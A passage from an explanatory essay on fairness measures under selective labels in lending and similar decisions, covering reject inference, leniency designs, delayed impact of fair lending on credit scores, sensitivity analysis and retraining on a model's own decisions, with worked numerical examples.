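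Defenders of the measures can use probabilities instead of yes-or-no facts about who would repay. If p is an applicant's chance of repaying the standard loan, the true positive rate becomes the sum of p over approved applicants, divided by the sum of p over all applicants. Suppose 100 people have a 90% chance of repaying and another 100 have a 60% chance, and the lender approves only the first group. Its true positive rate is 90 / 150, or 60%. The doubly robust estimator uses the same arithmetic, so the change adds no work for an analyst.

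A person's chance depends on what the analyst knows about her, as in the earlier example of loan officers' interviews. The group's rate is the same whatever information the analyst uses, as long as that information includes everything the lender used to decide.

It is, however, harder for any one refused applicant to complain of having been a false negative. The lender missed an expected 60 good loans among the second hundred people, but there may be no fact about which of those people would have repaid. This matters less for a complaint about the group, and equalised odds and equality of opportunity compare only groups.

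### What an experiment could check

The statistician Philip Dawid criticized potential outcomes more broadly, calling them "metaphysical" because nobody can observe both of them for the same person. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) replies that this is correct about the relationship between the two outcomes, but not about each outcome separately. A lender could approve a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and count how many repaid. That count could disprove a claim that 60% of such applicants would repay, so the claim is an ordinary scientific one.

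This reply works for counterfactual equalised odds, which uses only one potential outcome, but not for principal fairness, which uses both. Principal fairness is Imai and Jiang's requirement to treat people alike if the decision would affect them alike. *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025) explains that even a randomised experiment generally can't reveal what would have happened to a particular person under the other decision.

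Imai and Jiang get around this by also assuming monotonicity, which in their bail example means that detention never causes anyone to commit a crime they wouldn't have committed if released. Suppose 40% of a group would commit a crime if released and 10% if detained. Under monotonicity, 10% would commit one whatever the judge decided, 30% only if released, and 60% never. If the records also contain everything that influenced the judge, an analyst can estimate the detention rate for each of these three types.

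The results can be wrong if monotonicity doesn't hold. It doesn't hold in Imai and Jiang's own bail table, where some people would commit a crime only if detained. In each group, the judge in that table detains 20% of the people who would never commit a crime. An analyst who assumed monotonicity would calculate this rate as 29% for group A and 25% for group B, even with perfect knowledge of the crime rate under each decision, and would wrongly conclude that the judge violated principal fairness.

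Monotonicity would be especially awkward for loans if the outcome were a family's finances, because a loan may help some families and harm others.

Principal fairness may still be useful where the assumption is believable. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) proposes using a randomised trial to test whether giving judges a risk score makes their decisions fairer. For each type of defendant, researchers would estimate the largest difference between groups in judges' decisions, both with and without the score.

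### Fair predictions and fair results

The other main objection is that fairness depends on what decisions do to people, not on how accurate they are. Zezulka and Genin (2024) make this case in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*. The same mistake can help or harm someone, depending on the policy. Suppose an employment service overestimates a woman's risk of long-term unemployment. She may get a training place sooner if the service helps the people at highest risk first, or no place at all if it considers them hopeless.

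They tried out their alternative, prospective fairness, on Swiss records from 2003, comparing the existing gap between women's and men's rates of long-term unemployment with the gap they forecast under each policy. Long-term unemployment meant a year of continuous unemployment after a training programme began, or after an estimated start date for people who had no programme. The final data covered 64,296 people in German-speaking cantons. Half the records were for building the models and half for simulating policies, in four steps:

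1. Estimate each person's risk of long-term unemployment with no programme and with each of six programmes. On average, vocational training and computer courses each reduced the risk by about 11 percentage points, while job-search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points.
2. Build three scores that predict this risk: one with no fairness requirement, one adjusted towards demographic parity and one adjusted towards equality of opportunity.
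3. Rank people by score. One ranking, based on practice in Flanders, put those at highest risk first. The other, based on the Austrian proposal, put the middle 40% first and everyone else afterwards in random order.
4. Fill the programmes in that order, giving each person either the most effective programme with a free place or a random one. Repeat with up to five times as many places.

The table shows the results for the Flemish ranking when people got the most effective programme available.

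| Rate of long-term unemployment | Women | Men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Existing places, no fairness requirement | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Existing places, equality of opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Five times the places, no fairness requirement | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Five times the places, equality of opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

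Every version reduced unemployment for both sexes, but equality of opportunity left a larger gap between them than the unadjusted score did. The unadjusted score correctly identified a larger share of the women who became long-term unemployed than of the men, by 17 percentage points. Equality of opportunity narrowed that difference by lowering women's scores relative to men's, so fewer women got places in the effective programmes. Demographic parity also left a larger gap in unemployment than the unadjusted score did.

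With existing places and no fairness requirement, the Austrian ranking produced the same overall rate as the Flemish one, 38.6%, and a slightly larger gap, at 3.4 points. Choosing the best programme for each person, instead of a random one, lowered the overall rate by about 1.5 points with existing places and 3.7 points with five times as many.

These forecasts assume that the records include everything that affected both caseworkers' choices and people's job prospects. They also assume that each programme would work as well under the new policy as under the old one. That is hard to believe with five times as many places, because a course may work partly by helping one jobseeker beat another to a vacancy. The fall in the gap to 0.9 points depends heavily on this assumption.

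The study also equalised true positive rates only approximately, and for recorded outcomes, so it doesn't show what equalising counterfactual true positive rates would have done. Prospective fairness doesn't avoid the dispute about whether counterfactual facts exist either, because Zezulka and Genin had to estimate what would have happened to each person in programmes they never took.

*First-See-Then-Design* (2026) takes a similar approach to decisions in general. It weighs the decision-maker's benefit against a measure of inequality between groups in what people gain. The choice of measure depends on the theory of justice. An egalitarian measure could penalise any gap, for example, while one based on John Rawls's work could focus on the group that gains least.

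### When more loans lower credit scores

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked whether fairness measures help disadvantaged borrowers. In their model, a bank lends to people above a threshold. Repaying a loan raises a person's credit score, defaulting lowers it, and being refused has no effect on average. In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150, so a loan raises someone's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds.

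A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even. It will therefore refuse someone with a 75% chance, even though a loan would raise such applicants' scores on average.

Suppose a group has 500 people, with 100 at each of five different probabilities of repaying a loan. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

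| Lowest chance of repayment the bank accepts | True positive rate | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | +10.5 |
| 75% | 55% | +14.3 |
| 60% | 75% | +11.3 |
| 45% | 90% | +1.5 |
| 30% | 100% | −15.0 |

A bank that cared only about profit would stop at the first row of the table. Equality of opportunity could lead it to go further down. If the common true positive rate is 55%, the group's average score rises more than it would under a profit-seeking bank. At 90% the score still rises, but by less than under a profit-seeking bank. At about 91% it does not change, and at 100% it falls.

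Liu and colleagues prove that equality of opportunity can lead a bank to lend too much to a disadvantaged group when that group is a small enough part of the population. The bank then loses less by making bad loans to the small group than by turning away good customers in the large one. In this model, a bank that seeks only profit never lowers a group's average score, as long as the chance of repayment needed for the bank to profit is higher than the chance needed for the borrower's score to rise on average.

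Equality of opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 300 of its 1,000 members have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 10% chance. A profit-seeking bank approves only the 300, and so lends to 80% of those who would repay (the true positive rate). In the other group, 500 of 1,000 have a 95% chance and the rest have a 70% chance. The bank approves only the 500, who make up 58% of those who would repay. The disadvantaged group gets fewer loans but has the higher true positive rate, so the bank will equalise the rates partly by lending to fewer people in that group.

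Liu and colleagues also ran simulations with the 2003 TransRisk scores that Hardt and colleagues used, including only Black and white people. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, equality of opportunity and profit-seeking had similar effects on the average score of Black people, while demographic parity lowered it. When a default cost ten times as much, neither fairness measure lowered that average. So the harm that equality of opportunity can cause in theory didn't occur in either simulation.

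Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender that knows how loans affect credit scores could aim for the largest rise in a disadvantaged group's average score, within a limit on lost profit. In the example with 500 people, a lender that could afford it would accept everyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying. But the 75-point gain and 150-point loss are assumptions, and a credit score is only a rough guide to how well someone is doing.

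### When people respond to the rules

A lender's decision about one applicant may not change whether that person would repay, but its general policy might if people know about it in advance. Penn and Patty's model of behaviour is therefore a reason to doubt the remaining premise, that what people would do is a fixed standard.

In the model, each person decides whether to behave well, for example by complying with a regulation. An institution then makes a favourable or unfavourable decision on imperfect evidence. Good behaviour costs a person c, and a favourable decision is worth r. The person behaves well if:

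c ≤ r × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 30%, good behaviour raises the chance of a favourable decision by 50 percentage points. When that decision is worth $1,000, good behaviour is worth $500, and people will choose it if it costs them less than that.

Penn and Patty's way of satisfying both equalised odds and predictive parity is to adjust the rewards until both groups behave equally well. Three of their examples show when the rewards can be the same for both groups:

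| | Behave well with no reward: group X | Behave well with no reward: group Y | Rewards that equalise behaviour | Behave well afterwards, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour always harder for Y | 50% | 16% | Larger for Y than for X | 50% |
| Costs vary more in X | 50% | 16% | Equal | 84% |
| Costs vary more in X, but Y starts ahead | 50% | 84% | Equal, but penalising good behaviour | 16% |

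The last row would satisfy equalised odds and predictive parity by making both groups behave worse. Penn and Patty rule this out by also requiring that the institution's decisions not discourage good behaviour in any group.

Their model covers behaviour that people choose before the decision, such as paying taxes, but not anything already fixed, such as a criminal record. In lending, it fits paying bills on time in the hope of getting a mortgage better than it fits repaying the mortgage.

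### In defence of counting mistakes

The same formula gives an argument for equalised odds. If the reward is the same for everyone, equal error rates give both groups the same incentive to behave well. Equality of opportunity doesn't guarantee this. If the true positive rate were 80% in both groups but the false positive rates were 30% and 60%, good behaviour would be worth $500 to people in the first group and only $200 in the second.

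Defenders can also draw on Liu and colleagues, who found that fairness measures help in more circumstances when a bank underestimates a disadvantaged group's ability to repay. Such a bank already lends the group too little, so a rule that makes it lend more is less likely to make it lend too much. Liu and colleagues also expect a higher false negative rate in one group to widen the gap between groups over time, because its members miss more chances to raise their scores. If so, counting the bank's mistakes would help to predict the results that the critics care about.

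In the Swiss study, under the score that narrowed the gap most, a man who became long-term unemployed was less likely to have been flagged as high risk than a woman who did. A defender of equality of opportunity would object that he had as strong a claim to a training place as she did, whatever the averages for men and women. The gap would also narrow if men did worse, so a policy that narrows it doesn't necessarily help anyone.

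Zezulka and Genin ask institutions to forecast the effects of a fairness requirement on predictions before adopting it. They don't claim that such requirements always make matters worse, or that there is one correct measure of inequality. Their demand is modest, and someone who cares about error rates could accept it.

How much mistakes should count may depend on the institution. A public employment service exists to get people into work, so it makes sense to judge it by who finds work. A lender has no such duty to a group as a whole, and an applicant's most direct complaint against it is that it turned away someone who would have repaid. But a lender can do damage without making that mistake. In the example with 500 people, the bank that accepts everyone lowers the group's average credit score by 15 points.

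## Can the missing outcomes be estimated from existing records?

In the two-group example, 100 of the 500 refused applicants in group A would have repaid, compared with 300 of the 500 in group B. The true positive rates are therefore 82% and 60%, although the lender's records are the same for both groups.

Lenders have tried to estimate such numbers since at least the 1970s, long before anyone proposed equalised odds, using methods the credit industry calls reject inference. They wanted credit scores that would work for all applicants, not just for the kind of person they already lent to.

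### Reweighting borrowers

*Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) describes reweighting as perhaps the most common form of reject inference. An analyst uses the records to estimate each applicant's chance of approval, then groups applicants with similar chances into bands. Within each band, the borrowers also represent the applicants the lender refused. If the lender approved 50 of the 550 applicants in a band, each of the 50 counts as 11 people.

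Suppose the lender's records look like this for group A, and exactly the same for group B:

| Chance of approval | Approved | Repaid | Refused | Weight of each borrower | Estimated repayers among the refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 450 | 440 (98%) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Low | 50 | 10 (20%) | 500 | 11 | 100 |

Reweighting gives a true positive rate of 450 / 550, or 82%, in both groups. That is right for group A but 22 points too high for group B.

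The method works only if refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants in the same band. In group B, refused applicants would have repaid three times as often, because of something missing from the records. Perhaps the lender approved low scorers from group B only when a certain broker sent them, and that broker's customers were unusually bad risks. The lender would have no reason to suspect this, since the two sets of records are identical.

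The assumption can also fail when the new analysis leaves out a variable that affects repayment and that the old scorecard used. Crook and Banasik explain that this omission biases the estimates. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, give the example of a county court judgment, which in England and Wales is a court order to pay a debt. If the lender refused people with judgments, it has no records of how they would have repaid. An analyst who ignores judgments will then overestimate how likely the refused applicants were to repay. The error will be larger for a group in which judgments are more common.

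Other forms of reject inference assign outcomes to refused applicants more directly. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, compare several of them:

- The lender can label every refused applicant a defaulter. This leaves no false negatives, so the true positive rate is 100% in every group, just as it is when a lender leaves refused applicants out.
- In hard cut-off augmentation, a model trained on borrowers predicts each refused applicant's chance of default, and the analyst labels everyone above some threshold a defaulter. With a threshold of 50%, all 500 refused applicants in the example would count as defaulters, and the true positive rate would again be 100%.
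- Parcelling labels a share of each band as defaulters. The analyst usually sets this share higher than the default rate among borrowers in the band, on the view that refused applicants are riskier. In group B they were safer, so the adjustment would make the estimate worse.
- Heckman models, named after the economist James Heckman, estimate approval and repayment together. They allow for an unrecorded factor that affects both, but the usual versions rely on the unexplained part of each following a bell curve.

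### When lenders approved almost everyone

Researchers can test these methods only if they know how refused applicants would have behaved. One British lender made this possible by occasionally accepting almost everyone who applied and recording whom it would normally have refused. The data cover 12,208 applicants from 1997. An account counted as bad if the lender passed it on for debt recovery within 12 months.

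The lender would normally have accepted about two-thirds of these people, and nearly 30% of those turned out bad. Since 65% of all applicants were good, more than half of the people it would have refused must have been good. Its true positive rate would have been about 72%.

In *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models*, Banasik, Crook and Thomas (2003) used a sample of this kind to compare a model trained on acceptable applicants with one trained on everyone, and found only a minimal difference in accuracy at the lender's usual cut-offs. Crook and Banasik then tested reweighting. On a sample of all applicants, the area under the ROC curve was 0.782 for an ordinary model trained on acceptable applicants, 0.777 for a reweighted one, and 0.784 for a model trained on everyone. Even training on everyone improved accuracy very little, and reweighting slightly reduced it.

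Crook and Banasik also simulated stricter lenders. When a lender accepted only the top fifth of applicants, its model scored 0.865 on its own borrowers but 0.782 on all applicants, a gap they call "accept analysis delusion". Reweighting lowered the score on all applicants to 0.737. Labelling refused applicants with a hard cut-off made practically no difference, and they judged it "both useless and harmless".

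These results are less discouraging for fairness than they look, because the tests mostly measured ranking. A lender can rank applicants correctly without knowing how many of those it refused would have repaid, but it needs that number to calculate a true positive rate. Crook and Banasik concluded that useful reject inference seems to depend on accurately estimating the share of all applicants who would repay. For the strictest lender, knowing this share and moving the cut-off to match raised the proportion of correct classifications from 70.2% to 72.6%, compared with about 73.5% for a model trained on all applicants.

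In *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, Barakova, Glennon and Palvia evaluated the credit industry's practice of using other payment records as a proxy for how refused applicants would have performed. Using a national sample of credit bureau records, they found that ignoring refused applicants significantly affected the accuracy of forecasts.

### A test with random loans

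Kozodoi and colleagues had more recent data from Monedo, a company that made very small loans in Spain. Monedo had accepted 39,579 of the applicants in the data and refused 18,047. It had approved another 1,967 at random, including people it would normally have refused. Borrowers counted as bad if they fell behind for at least three months in a row. This happened to 39% of the borrowers accepted in the usual way and 66% of those approved at random.

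They trained models in several ways and tested each one on the random loans. The last column gives the share of bad loans if the lender accepted the 20% to 40% of applicants with the best scores.

| Treatment of refused applicants | Area under ROC curve | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
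| Heckman model (two-step) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Kozodoi and colleagues' own method, bias-aware self-learning, sets aside refused applicants who are either very unlike borrowers or nearly indistinguishable from them. A simple model then labels the remaining cases it is most confident about, marking more as bad than good, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. Ignoring the people whose outcomes are hardest to guess improves the score, but a fairness check has to include them because some of them are false negatives.

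Their results on evaluation are more relevant to fairness. They compared ways of predicting how well a model would do on the random loans without using data from those loans. Predictions based only on accepted applicants were typically off by 0.12 for the area under the ROC curve, and reweighting did no better. For the share of bad loans among accepted applicants, the typical error was 3.6 percentage points without accounting for refused applicants and 3.2 with reweighting. The doubly robust estimator, which combines reweighting with a predictive model, was off by 11.7 points. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute its poor performance partly to the changes they had to make for credit scoring and partly to the difficulty of predicting from 2,409 variables.

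Their alternative, Bayesian evaluation, was off by only 0.011 for the area under the ROC curve and 1.3 points for the share of bad loans. It starts from an estimate of each refused applicant's chance of default, such as the score the lender used to refuse them. It then randomly draws an outcome for each of them according to that chance and calculates the measure as if the drawn outcomes were real. It repeats this many times and averages the results.

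An analyst could calculate true positive rates in the same way. But Kozodoi and colleagues don't report how accurate the estimates were for different groups, and an average can be right even when one group's figure is too high and another's is too low. Monedo also fully automated its approvals, so its records probably contained most of what determined its decisions. In simulations where staff overrode the scorecard for reasons missing from the data, Bayesian evaluation became less accurate, although it was still more accurate than ignoring refused applicants. For training models, Heckman's approach began to outperform self-learning once staff overrode more than 20% of decisions.

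### How an estimate can hide a gap

Valdrighi and colleagues worked out how mistakes in filling in outcomes affect a fairness check. The lender uses the real outcomes of people it approved and a model's predictions for those it refused. For equality of opportunity, the true positive rate it measures in each group is then:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − r × ε / φ)

Here r is the share of the group that the lender refused, and φ is the share of the whole group counted as repaying once the model's predictions are included. The model's error, ε, is the share of refused people it predicts would repay minus the share who actually would.

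Reweighting implied that 20% of refused applicants would repay in each group. If a model predicts the same thing, the formula gives:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused (r) | 50% | 50% |
| Refused applicants predicted to repay | 20% | 20% |
| Refused applicants who would repay | 20% | 60% |
| Error (ε) | 0 | −40 points |
| Whole group counted as repaying (φ) | 55% | 55% |
| Multiplier (1 − r × ε / φ) | 1 | 1.36 |
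| True rate | 82% | 60% |
| Measured rate | 82% | 82% |

The measured gap is zero and the real gap is 22 points. The model missed 200 people in group B who would have repaid (false negatives). A lender that adjusts its decisions to reduce the measured gap could widen the real one, because it may end up exploiting the model's errors instead of treating people more equally.

Valdrighi and colleagues also give conditions that guarantee a small real gap. The real gap stays within five percentage points if the measured gap is at most 2.5 points and r × ε / φ differs by at most 2.5 points between the groups. Both limits become stricter if the model overestimates repayment in either group. In the example, the measured gap is well within its limit, but r × ε / φ differs by 36 points between the groups (0 in group A and −36 points in group B).

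The lender can't check the second condition directly, because ε depends on outcomes it never saw. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the model's error by reweighting data from past borrowers. They add a safety margin, which shrinks as the number of borrowers increases and grows as borrowers and refused applicants become less alike. The practical version of their condition uses the estimate plus this margin.

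The proof treats the margin as a limit on errors in both directions, but the margin limits only how far the model could overestimate repayment. If the estimated error were −40 points and the margin were 40, the two would add up to zero and group B would appear to have no problem. Deriving a limit on underestimates as well would fix this.

A two-sided margin still wouldn't help with the broker, because the estimate depends on the same assumption as any other reweighting. Low scorers in group B who borrowed repaid 20% of the time, exactly as the model predicts, so the model's estimated error would be zero however much data the lender collected.

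### Learning while lending

Valdrighi and colleagues built these conditions into an algorithm called SELLF, which learns whom to approve and predicts the missing outcomes at the same time. SELLF applies one penalty when the measured gap exceeds half the permitted gap, and another when the people it refuses differ too much from those it has approved. The second penalty pushes it to approve some riskier applicants, whose outcomes can then be observed.

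The test of SELLF used a simulated lender and the 2003 credit scores for Black and white people that Hardt and colleagues had used. In the simulation, a score rises one step after repayment and falls one step after default. The lender breaks even on loans to people with an 80% chance of repaying. Each algorithm began with a balance of 1,000.

| Algorithm | Gap in true positive rates | Balance |
|---|---|---|
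| Seeks only profit | 38 points | 1,625 |
| Three that measure fairness among approved applicants | 30 to 41 points | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| One that can see every outcome | 5 points | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 1,246 |

The three algorithms that measured fairness among approved applicants did little or nothing to reduce the gap. The true positive rate among those applicants is always 100%, so the algorithms detected no gap to correct. SELLF reduced the gap about as much as the algorithm that had every applicant's outcome, but it earned much less than the profit-seeking lender.

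SELLF was less successful in a simulation of school admissions, where the aim was to make the two groups equally likely to pass an exam. The gap between the groups was 12 points with SELLF and 15 with the algorithm that optimized only for reward. No algorithm got the gap below the target of five.

In the lending simulation, repayment depends only on a person's group and credit score, and SELLF is given both. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm works when its main assumption is true. It doesn't test whether the algorithm works when loan officers know things about applicants that aren't in the file.

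### Strict and lenient loan officers

If a lender assigns applications to loan officers at random, it can learn something about refused applicants even when the officers use unrecorded information. Each officer then sees a similar mix of people, so a lenient officer's borrowers show what would have happened to some of the people a strict officer refused.

Suppose the lender in the example has twice as many applications, 2,000 from each group. It sends half of each group to a strict officer, who approves 40%, and half to a lenient one, who approves 60%.

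| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict officer: approved, of 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Of whom repaid | 395 (99%) | 375 (94%) |
| Lenient officer: approved, of 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Of whom repaid | 505 (84%) | 525 (88%) |

Overall, the lender still approves half of each group and 90% of borrowers repay, so the combined records look the same as before. The difference between the groups appears only when the lender examines each officer's records separately.

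*The Selective Labels Problem* uses this kind of variation in a technique called contraction, which compares a model with human decision-makers. To test whether a model would choose better than the strict officer in group A, an analyst uses the model to rank the lenient officer's 600 borrowers, removes the lowest-ranked 200, and counts the defaults among the other 400. If there are three, the model has done better than the strict officer, who had five.

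With contraction, the analyst doesn't have to guess what refused applicants would have done, but can't test a policy more generous than the most lenient officer's. The result is also misleading if the model would have approved many of the 400 people the lenient officer refused, because the analyst has to leave them out. Contraction counts bad loans made but not good loans missed, so it doesn't give the true positive rate.

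The officers' records can still narrow the range of possible true positive rates. Of 1,000 applicants from group A, at least 505 would repay, because that many repaid the lenient officer. At most 905 would repay, which assumes that everyone the lenient officer refused would have repaid too. The lender as a whole lends to 450 good borrowers per 1,000 applicants, so its true positive rate is between 50% and 89%. For group B the range is 49% to 86%. Without the comparison between officers, both ranges ran from 47% to 100%.

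### Extending the line

To get a single figure, the analyst has to estimate what would happen if an officer approved everyone. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull did this for bail judges in New York City by extrapolating from judges who released different shares of defendants to a hypothetical judge who released them all. They could then compare how often judges released Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

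In the lending example, the repayment rate among group A's borrowers falls by about 15 percentage points as the approval rate rises from 40% to 60%. If it kept falling in a straight line, it would be 55% when everyone was approved, so 1,100 of the group's 2,000 applicants would repay. In group B the repayment rate falls by about 6 points, and the same method gives 75%, or 1,500 applicants. The lender approved 900 good borrowers from each group, so the true positive rates are 82% for group A and 60% for group B. These rates are correct, and the analyst found them without knowing why the officers refused anyone.

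But the straight line is a guess. Another analyst might assume that the people both officers would refuse would repay at the same rate as the extra 200 people the lenient officer approved in each group, of whom 110 (55%) repaid in group A and 150 (75%) in group B. The true positive rates would then be 62% and 55%, a gap of about 8 points instead of 22. The records fit both assumptions equally well, and the choice between them matters less if some officers approve nearly everyone.

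Economists use the same variation to estimate the effects of decisions such as imprisonment, an approach they call a leniency design. *Leniency Designs* (2025) notes that many institutions assign cases at random to be fair, while in others, processes such as shift rotations have much the same effect. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) applies the idea to selective labels and studies when an analyst can determine a model's errors from such records.

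According to *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024), these designs usually require random assignment and a decision-maker who affects the outcome only through the decision. A lender could easily violate the second condition. If the lenient officer also gives people longer to repay, more of them will repay, and refused applicants will look like better risks than they would be on the strict officer's terms.

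The other usual requirement is monotonicity, which here means the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would. Otherwise the extra 200 borrowers aren't just people the strict officer would have refused, and their repayment rate could be misleading. The bounds of 50% to 89% and 49% to 86% depend on the other two assumptions but not on this one.

*A Sharp Test* also derives patterns that must appear in the data if the assumptions hold. If the patterns are missing, at least one assumption is false, but finding them doesn't prove that the assumptions hold.

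Simple measures of leniency can bias the comparison when there are many officers. An officer who handled only a few cases may look lenient because of one unusual applicant, whose outcome then influences the comparison twice. *Leniency Designs* recommends an estimator that avoids this bias even with many decision-makers.

None of this is available to a lender that uses a single automated scorecard, because it has no lenient officer to learn from.

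### A range of equally good models

Some methods report a range instead of one figure, and readers need to know what varies within it. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* looks at models that predict about equally well overall and finds the smallest and largest gaps between groups among them. The idea is that a lender will find it harder to justify its model if another is just as accurate and has a smaller gap.

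The method fills in missing outcomes by training a model on people who got loans and using it to predict the risk of default for everyone else. One version keeps borrowers' real outcomes, and another replaces those with predictions too. The method then searches for the models with the smallest and largest gaps.

The paper tried this on 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia from people new to the bank. About 45% led to a loan. Applicants from disadvantaged regions submitted 21.7% of applications but received 19.7% of loans. Because nobody knew how the applicants without loans would have repaid, the paper used a fifth of the data to build models of the bank's decisions and of default. It then generated artificial decisions and outcomes for testing.

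For every model, testing only on people with loans understated the gap in average predicted risk between regions. Filling in the missing outcomes before training usually produced models with smaller gaps and similar accuracy. This measure of the gap is closer to demographic parity than to equality of opportunity.

The paper also applied the method to COMPAS, with reoffending as the outcome. Among people who didn't reoffend, COMPAS's average predicted risk was 17 points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. Models based only on age and number of prior offences, with nearly the same overall accuracy, had gaps of 4 to 12 points. Among people who did reoffend, the gap was 16 points for COMPAS and 5 to 13 for the other models. So the gaps could have been smaller, but the search found no model of this kind that removed them without losing accuracy.

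These ranges don't include uncertainty about the missing outcomes. In the lending experiment, every model depended on the same predictions for people without loans, so an error in those predictions would shift the whole range. The artificial defaults also came from a model trained on borrowers, so people with matching records were guaranteed to behave alike, with or without loans. The COMPAS data left out people who had stayed in jail, and the paper didn't correct for their absence.

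### A range of possible outcomes

Sensitivity analysis instead varies the assumption about the missing outcomes. Rambachan and colleagues did this by limiting how much default rates could differ between people with and without loans. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), by Fawkes and colleagues, applies sensitivity analysis to fairness measures more generally. According to Valdrighi and colleagues, the paper found selection bias, which includes selective labels, in 85% of the benchmark datasets it audited.

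In the two-group example, the model predicts that 20% of refused applicants in each group would repay. An analyst can check how the results would change if the real figure were somewhat higher or lower, including if it were higher in one group and lower in the other.

| Largest error allowed in the 20% estimate | Possible true positive rate in each group | Largest possible gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
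| None | 82% | 0 points |
| 5 points | 78% to 86% | 7 points |
| 10 points | 75% to 90% | 15 points |
| 20 points | 69% to 100% | 31 points |
| 40 points | 60% to 100% | 40 points |

An analyst can also start from a conclusion and work out how large an error would overturn it. Suppose the lender wants to claim that its true positive rates are within five points of each other. That claim would be wrong if the estimates for the two groups were off by 3.5 points in opposite directions, and few lenders could predict the behaviour of people they refused that precisely.

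Reporting a range is more informative than reporting a single estimate, but the records don't determine how much error to allow. An analyst who allowed 10 points would report that group B's true positive rate was between 75% and 90%. That range excludes the real rate of 60% because the model's estimate for that group is off by 40 points.

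## What happens when a system is retrained on its own decisions, and does lending at random help?

Lenders rarely train a model once and leave it alone. They retrain it on their newer loans, so a wrong guess about refused applicants can affect whom they refuse next. Each round of this loop has four steps:

1. The lender uses its model to approve some applicants and refuse the rest.
2. It learns which of the approved applicants repay.
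3. It trains a new model on those loans.
4. It uses the new model to judge the next applicants.

Retraining on new data won't necessarily correct the model's mistakes, because the data come only from the kinds of people the lender already approves. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every applicant would repay.

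There are two kinds of applicant, a common kind (90%) and a rare kind (10%). The model has a single setting, θ, which can't go below zero. At zero, everyone's predicted chance of repaying is 50%. Raising θ increases the prediction for the rare kind and lowers it for the common kind by the same amount. The lender approves anyone whose prediction is at least 50%.

If the lender knew how everyone would behave, it would set θ to zero, because any higher setting makes the predictions worse for 90% of applicants. Everyone would then score 50% and get a loan. But suppose it starts with θ slightly above zero, so the rare kind score 52% and the common kind 48%. It lends only to the rare kind, and they all repay. Its predictions for these borrowers were too low, so retraining on their loans raises θ to its limit. If that limit is 3, the rare kind now score 95% and the common kind 5%.

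From then on, the lender refuses 90% of applicants. None of its loans goes bad, so its records give it no reason to change. If the two kinds were social groups, their true positive rates would be 100% and 0%.

The model in this example is unusually rigid, and a more flexible one could raise its predictions for both kinds at once. But the applicants never change their behaviour in response to the lender, so missing outcomes alone can cause the problem.

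### When retraining settles down

People often do respond to a model, and then retraining has to keep up with them. Perdomo and colleagues call the usual procedure repeated risk minimisation. In each round, the lender picks the model with the smallest average error on the population that resulted from using the previous model:

θ_next = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over people Z drawn from 𝒟(θ_current)

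A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model. The lender then has no reason to retrain, because no other model would do better on the people it now faces.

With the coin that responds to forecasts, a forecaster who starts at 50% sees heads 70% of the time and changes the forecast to 70%. The coin then lands heads 74% of the time, and 74.8% after the next update. The forecasts approach the stable point of 75%, where the forecast equals the chance of heads. Each round cuts the remaining distance to a fifth, because each extra point in the forecast adds only 0.2 points to the chance of heads. If it added more than one point, the forecasts would move away from the point where the two are equal.

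Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if ε × β / γ is less than 1, where:

- ε measures how much the population changes when the model changes.
- β measures how much a change in the data alters the direction in which training moves the model.
- γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting.

If people don't react too strongly and the data identify one best model clearly enough, each round of retraining shrinks the distance to the stable point by at least this ratio. Otherwise, retraining may never settle.

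A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one. The coin's stable forecast is 75%, but a forecast of 83% has a smaller average error. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models must be close together under somewhat similar conditions. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check. Checking stability requires testing a model only on the population that results from using it, while checking optimality requires comparing it with every other model on the populations those models would produce.

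A stable model isn't necessarily fair either. The lender that charged group A 11% interest and group B 25% had a stable model, because the default rates would have been the same at every retraining.

The convergence result also assumes that the lender sees everyone's outcome. In the example with two kinds of applicant, nobody reacts to the model, so ε is zero and the condition holds. Retraining on everyone's outcomes would reach the right model in one round, but retraining only on approved applicants converges to a model that refuses 90% of applicants.

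### Preparing for the worst case

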